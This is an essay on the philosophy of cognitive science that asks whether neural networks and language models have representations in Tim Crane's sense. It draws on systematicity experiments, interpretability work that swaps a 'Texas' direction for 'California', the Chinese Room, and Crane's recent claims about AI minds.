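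The evidence comes from common sense, which does limit what it can support. It is strong for adults' beliefs about who loves whom, but much weaker for animals. Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that few animals could learn to pick a square larger than a triangle but not a triangle larger than a square. Common sense is also better evidence about what people think than about how their brains encode it. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves point out that a thought with complex content need not have a complex representation. Everyone can agree that the thought about Anthony involves Anthony, Cleopatra and love. The dispute is about whether the brain state has corresponding parts.

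### Testing networks on new combinations

Researchers can test whether a network can be systematic without built-in symbols. The philosopher and computer scientist Robert Hadley proposed tests of increasing difficulty. A network passes the easiest if it copes with new sequences of familiar words. A harder test requires it to accept "Mary loves John" when "Mary" never came before the verb in training, and the hardest requires it to get the meaning right as well. More than twenty-five years after the 1988 paper, no network had passed the hardest test across a full range of new inputs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

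Networks of that period were often poorer models of thinking than their symbolic rivals. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024) contrasts this record sharply with the recent successes of deep networks, which have many layers of hidden units. Today's language models handle "Cleopatra loves Anthony" easily. But they learn from so much text that it is hard to find a combination of ordinary words they were not trained on, so researchers often use invented languages.

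In *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni compared how people and a neural network interpret new combinations of words. People saw made-up words paired with rows of coloured circles. If "dax" meant a red circle, "dax fep" meant three red circles and "zup" meant a yellow circle, they had to work out that "zup fep" meant three yellow circles. They answered correctly about 81% of the time. Lake and Baroni trained a standard type of network on many small languages like this one, changing the word meanings each time so that it could not memorise them. The network then did about as well as the people, at 82%, and made some of the same kinds of mistake. It failed when the correct answer was longer than those in its training.

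The researchers in that experiment deliberately trained the network to combine parts. In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025), Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug asked whether ordinary training could be enough. They trained standard networks on tasks built from a fixed stock of components, then tested them on combinations left out of training. Given enough data, large enough networks generalised to the new combinations, provided that the training examples covered the range of possible tasks well. They also proved that the number of units needed grows only in proportion to the number of components, even though the number of combinations can grow far faster. For example, twenty components that may each be present or absent give over a million combinations.

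These results count against the claim that only a system with built-in classical symbols could explain systematicity, but they don't settle whether the trained networks have acquired something like symbols. Redhardt and colleagues found that when a network generalised well, the components of a task could be recovered from a weighted sum of its hidden activations, much as Anthony can be recovered from the grid. Aydede could count this as a learned language of thought, while Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that the components are still not literally present.

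The experiments also don't show that people become systematic in the same way. Children do not practise on thousands of invented languages, and two systems can give the same answers by different means. Evidence about human architecture would have to come from people: the order in which children master new combinations, the errors adults make under pressure, and brain recordings that show whether the pattern of activity for Anthony is similar when he loves and when he is loved.

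## Do neural networks represent anything in Crane's sense?

Neural networks clearly represent things in a loose sense. Crane defines a computer as a device that processes representations, so if a neural network is a computer, it contains representations of some kind. The harder question is whether any state of a network is about something in the way that a belief is. A belief that Nixon visited China is about China whether or not anybody interprets it, whereas the digits on a calculator's display stand for numbers only because people use them that way.

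Crane writes in *Consciousness and the mechanical mind* that representation "essentially carries with it the idea of correctness and incorrectness". Representation therefore requires more than carrying information. In his 1990 paper on the language of thought, Crane mentioned in passing that a tree's rings can represent its age. But if a tree grows two rings in one unusual year, only a person who counts the rings and gets the age wrong has made a mistake.

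### Why causes alone may not be enough

Some philosophers have tried to explain representation in terms of causes. In the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Suppose sheep reliably cause a certain state in Alf, and one evening a distant goat causes it too. Alf seems to have mistaken a goat for a sheep. But distant goats in poor light also reliably cause the state, so the theory implies that the state means "sheep or distant goat" and that Alf is right. To avoid this, a defender of the theory has to pick out the causes that fix the meaning without relying on the notion of a correct response.

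Crane concluded in 2003 that reductive accounts of representation fail to explain misrepresentation and the complexity of thought. Even if sheep cause thoughts about sheep, nothing so simple causes the thought that wool prices might fall next year. He suggested that representation may be a basic concept in the theory of mind that can't be analysed further, in which case correctness is basic too. He did not think this made representation supernatural, and he saw no reason to deny that its underlying mechanisms are causal.

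Crane concluded that the Mentalese hypothesis takes representation for granted, and that we have no reason to believe that being a computer is enough to make something think.

Crane did not apply these points to networks, but they carry over easily. The weights of a network explain how one pattern of activation leads to another, but not why a pattern is about Texas. In *Tim Crane on Minds, Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, Nenu asked Crane whether neural networks implement our language of thought. That is a different question, because if the answer were yes, we would know how a network's states are structured but not what makes them mean anything.

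These points apply to neural networks only in part. Even if a computer does not think simply by being a computer, it might think because of how it learned or what it is connected to. And if representation has no reductive analysis, there is no list of conditions that a network could fail to meet. Crane's anti-reductionism therefore makes it as hard to prove that networks don't represent anything as to prove that they do.

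### Meaning and structure

Crane's 1990 argument against Stich, who wanted a psychology of syntax without meaning, is more helpful. Crane asked how anyone using such a theory could tell which properties of a brain state are syntactic. Fodor's answer is that they are the physical properties through which a concept shared by different beliefs affects what a person infers and does. For example, if Alf believes that eggs are poisonous and that this is an egg, the two beliefs share the concept of an egg, and he will refuse to eat it.

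Stich could not appeal to shared concepts. He could try to explain the same behaviour that Fodor did, but everyday descriptions of behaviour already involve meaning. Waving at a friend and punching him playfully on the arm are both greetings only because of the thoughts behind them. If Stich instead ignored everyday descriptions and looked only at causes and effects, nothing would make the structure he found syntactic. Crane compared it to a railway, where engines and carriages combine into "well-formed" trains and a timetable governs their movements, yet nobody would conclude that the railway has a syntax.

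Crane set connectionism aside in that paper, so applying his argument to networks is an inference, though a natural one. A network has plenty of causal structure, as the railway does. But we are justified in calling part of it a representation only if there is something we can't explain without saying what that part means.

### Changing Texas to California

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI models, have found a good candidate for representation in Crane's sense. A language model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have stored a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of their models did the latter.

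Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested this in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model that anyone can download. For each word or part of a word in its input, the model keeps a list of 2,560 numbers, which each of its 34 layers updates in turn. The researchers worked out a "direction" for each word, meaning the change to the list at a given layer that would do most to make the model output that word, on average over many texts. They then replaced one word's direction with another's:

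new list = old list − *a* × (Texas direction) + *s* × |*a*| × (California direction)

Here *a* is the amount of the Texas direction in the old list, and *s* sets the strength of the replacement. For example, suppose the list has only three numbers, the Texas direction is (1, 0, 0), the California direction is (0, 1, 0) and the old list is (3, 1, 2). Then *a* is 3, and a replacement of strength 1 gives (0, 4, 2). The real directions are spread over many of the 2,560 numbers, so the code is distributed.

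The researchers made this swap at the word "Dallas" in layer 21, with a strength of 4. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 92% before the swap and "Sacramento" 89% after it. In a larger set of questions about states and countries, such swaps could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. In a simpler test, where the prompt named a country and the model gave its capital, the best swaps worked for 73% of pairs, while random changes of the same size never worked.

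The Texas state could also be read at the end of the question, where the model produces its answer, but changing it there had no effect. So a network can carry information it does not use, just as a tree's rings carry information the tree does not use. The Texas state at "Dallas" is different because later processing depends on it.

Researchers have found similar results in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identified a group of "Texas" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers suppressed this group, the model named the capitals of other states instead. One of the six groups they tested, for the general idea of a state, did not change the model's top answer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports finding the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 such questions. Suppressing it made the correct answer less likely and amplifying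 it made that answer more likely, even for questions the model had initially got wrong.

The evidence is best for names of places. When Zahedi and colleagues tried to swap words with this method in questions about opposites and French translations, they almost always failed. Copying the whole list of numbers from a prompt containing the new word worked at least 80% of the time, so the list contained the information, but the word's direction did not capture it.

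In every successful swap, the answer becomes the capital of the new place. We can't state that pattern without mentioning places and their capitals. One could still describe all of this without mentioning meaning, as arithmetic that makes one string of letters more likely than another, and Crane conceded a similar point to Stich about the brain. But that description would leave out the pattern. By the standard of Crane's own argument, this is a good reason to treat the Texas state as a representation.

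A sceptic can reply that the meaning exists only in the researchers' description. Crane pointed out that people can make sense of a system of uninterpreted shapes by thinking of it *as if* it were a language.

### The case for saying the representations are the network's own

The best answer to that sceptic is that nobody assigned the Texas state its role. Engineers decide what a calculator's digits stand for, but training produced the Texas state, and it was affecting answers before anyone found it, so people's use of the state cannot explain why it works.

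Training may also supply a standard of correctness. A heart that doesn't pump is defective because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Some philosophers explain misrepresentation similarly. If training strengthened a state because it helped the network answer questions about Texas, the state is in error when a question about Denver triggers it. Crane (2024) argues in *What can philosophy tell us?* that training requires a goal, because without one there would be no success or failure. He was arguing against general intelligence, but his point also implies that a trained network has something to succeed or fail at.

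It is less clear that the goal is truth. Language models first learn to predict text. If most texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia, this training would reward "Sydney". The resulting state would guide the model to predict the text correctly, but it would be wrong about Australia. The same problem arose when NETtalk "corrected" inconsistencies in its training text. Later training that rewards correct answers brings the goal closer to truth, but people still choose which answers to reward.

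Crane would probably object that a theory based on training is another attempt at reduction. But its defenders can agree that representation has no definition in causal terms and still treat the origin and effects of the network's Texas state as evidence that it represents Texas. Crane's arguments from 2003 do not rule out this position.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Even if they are right about the outputs, their argument doesn't extend to internal states. As Crane noted, Mentalese symbols, if they exist, have their meaning without anyone intentionally using them, and the same could be true of a network's states.

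### Can a network escape the Chinese Room?

John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that computation is not enough for understanding. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book for manipulating the characters. To people outside the room, the answers seem to come from a native speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program does not by itself produce understanding.

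David Chalmers argued in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992) that networks are less vulnerable to this argument. In a classical program, the rules apply to the same things that represent. The conjunction machine's & is both the mark that the scanner erases and the symbol for "and", and nothing inside the mark could give it meaning. In a network with distributed representations, the rules apply to units and weights, while patterns over many units do the representing. The individual units may mean nothing, but that doesn't show that the patterns are meaningless. The patterns also have internal structure that can reflect what they represent, since similar things can have similar patterns.

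The Texas direction fits this description quite well, but the levels are not always so clearly divided. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also reports single neurons with meaningful descriptions.

Searle responded to connectionism by replacing his Chinese room with a gym full of people who act as the units of a network. None of them understands Chinese either. This doesn't refute Chalmers, who never claimed that the units understand anything. But Chalmers's argument doesn't show that the whole gym understands Chinese. It removes one reason for denying that networks have meaningful states, but other kinds of evidence are needed to show that they do.

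Intuitions about the Chinese room and the Chinese gym may not be reliable either. *Consciousness and the mechanical mind* cites an example from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland as a reminder that imagination can mislead. In it, a man waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves.

### Crane on today's machines

Crane's recent statements about AI are more negative than his conclusions in 2003. In *Computers don't give a damn*, Crane (2020) reviewed a book by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argues that computers can reckon but lack judgement. The review's subtitle refers to the "improbability" of genuine thinking machines. The summary of Crane's *The AI ethics hoax* makes the stronger claim that machines "are not, and will never be, conscious". In *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence*, a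 talk in Prague, Crane (2025) argued that computational AI can never have general intelligence, partly because "intelligence" is not a category that psychology can use.

These claims are distinct, since a machine that is not conscious might still represent. Crane connects the topics most directly in his 2026 writing. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?* (2026), he replies to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who doubts that today's language models are candidates for sentience but takes the possibility seriously for future AI. Crane accuses Birch of conflating the idea of an artificial mind with "real existing AI", which is computational. Someone might one day build an artificial mind by other means, but that would tell us little about computers.

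Crane also thinks Birch does not adequately distinguish a simulation from a replica. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, while a replica of a heart can pump blood. But some simulations reproduce what they simulate. A computer that simulates someone adding two numbers also adds them. The distinction alone cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like a storm or more like addition.

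Crane's third complaint is that Birch begs the question by appealing to computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to carry out the right computations. This is fair if Birch simply assumes functionalism, but functionalists have arguments for it, and Crane's own starting point also needs support.

That starting point emerges in his two-part interview with Alex Arnold. In the first part, *At Sea About Ourselves*, Crane argued that AI machines are just computers. Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, restates the argument, and Crane endorses the restatement:

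1. To have a mind, a thing must be an organism with a point of view, perhaps a single, unified one.
2. It is hard to see how the architecture of a system such as Claude or ChatGPT could support a single point of view. Hundreds of thousands of people may be prompting the same model at once, and if one person produced all the resulting text, we would suspect some sort of breakdown.
3. So these systems do not have minds.

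The argument in the second step counts all of a model's conversations together. They share weights, but each has its own activations. When Zahedi and colleagues changed Texas to California, they affected one run of the model and did not change the weights. If anything has a point of view, it could be the single conversation rather than the model. Crane could reply that a conversation is too brief and too easily steered to count, and that it is certainly not an organism.

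The argument therefore depends mostly on the first step, which does not follow from anything Crane wrote about representation in 2003. A passage in *Consciousness and the mechanical mind* counts against it. Crane imagines a zombie, an exact physical copy of himself with no consciousness. He writes that there is no such thing as the zombie's point of view, but adds that perhaps it could have "all sorts of unconscious mental states". If so, something can have mental states without a point of view. The remark is tentative, and a zombie is still a living body, so the passage does not show that a computer could have mental states.

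Those who think a state's causal and informational role is enough for representation will say that the Texas state represents Texas in a limited way, whether or not the network has a point of view. Crane can accept every experimental result and reply that the state represents Texas only for us. The interpretability evidence makes that reply harder to defend than it was for calculators, because people did not give the state its role, but the evidence does not show that the state belongs to a mind.

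### What better performance could show

The best language models do as well as people, or better, on many tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. In December 2026 the neuroscientist Steve Fleming called AI's advances in mathematics over the previous few weeks "staggering". In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) doubts both that AI is obviously not conscious and that it probably already is. He thinks models have developed capacities that people until recently associated firmly with the human mind, and that we will need psychology as well as computer science to understand them.

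Crane's main claims do not depend on what AI can do. He told Arnold that "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational". A person who thinks unintelligently is still thinking, and a mathematical proof may be brilliant without showing that its producer has thoughts. No level of performance could distinguish a perfect simulation of a thinker from a replica, since both would give the same answers.

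Other claims are easier to challenge. The 2024 slides list ChatGPT with the chess computer Deep Blue among "special purpose machines", a label that fits poorly now that one model can write software, discuss poetry and prove theorems. The claim that AI systems lack a single point of view also depends partly on how they behave. A system that kept a consistent outlook across all its conversations, remembered them and corrected its own mistakes would weaken that claim, though it still wouldn't be an organism.

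Behaviour should presumably still count for something, however. Crane describes the mind as a causal mechanism that has its effects in behaviour, and we normally judge what other people believe from what they say and do. Language models call for caution because they learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they could sound like people for reasons quite unlike ours. Evidence about their inner workings is therefore more valuable than another impressive result. It would help to know, for example, whether the internal state that leads a model from Dallas to Austin also guides its output when it plans a route through Texas, or when it detects that it has put Dallas in the wrong US state.
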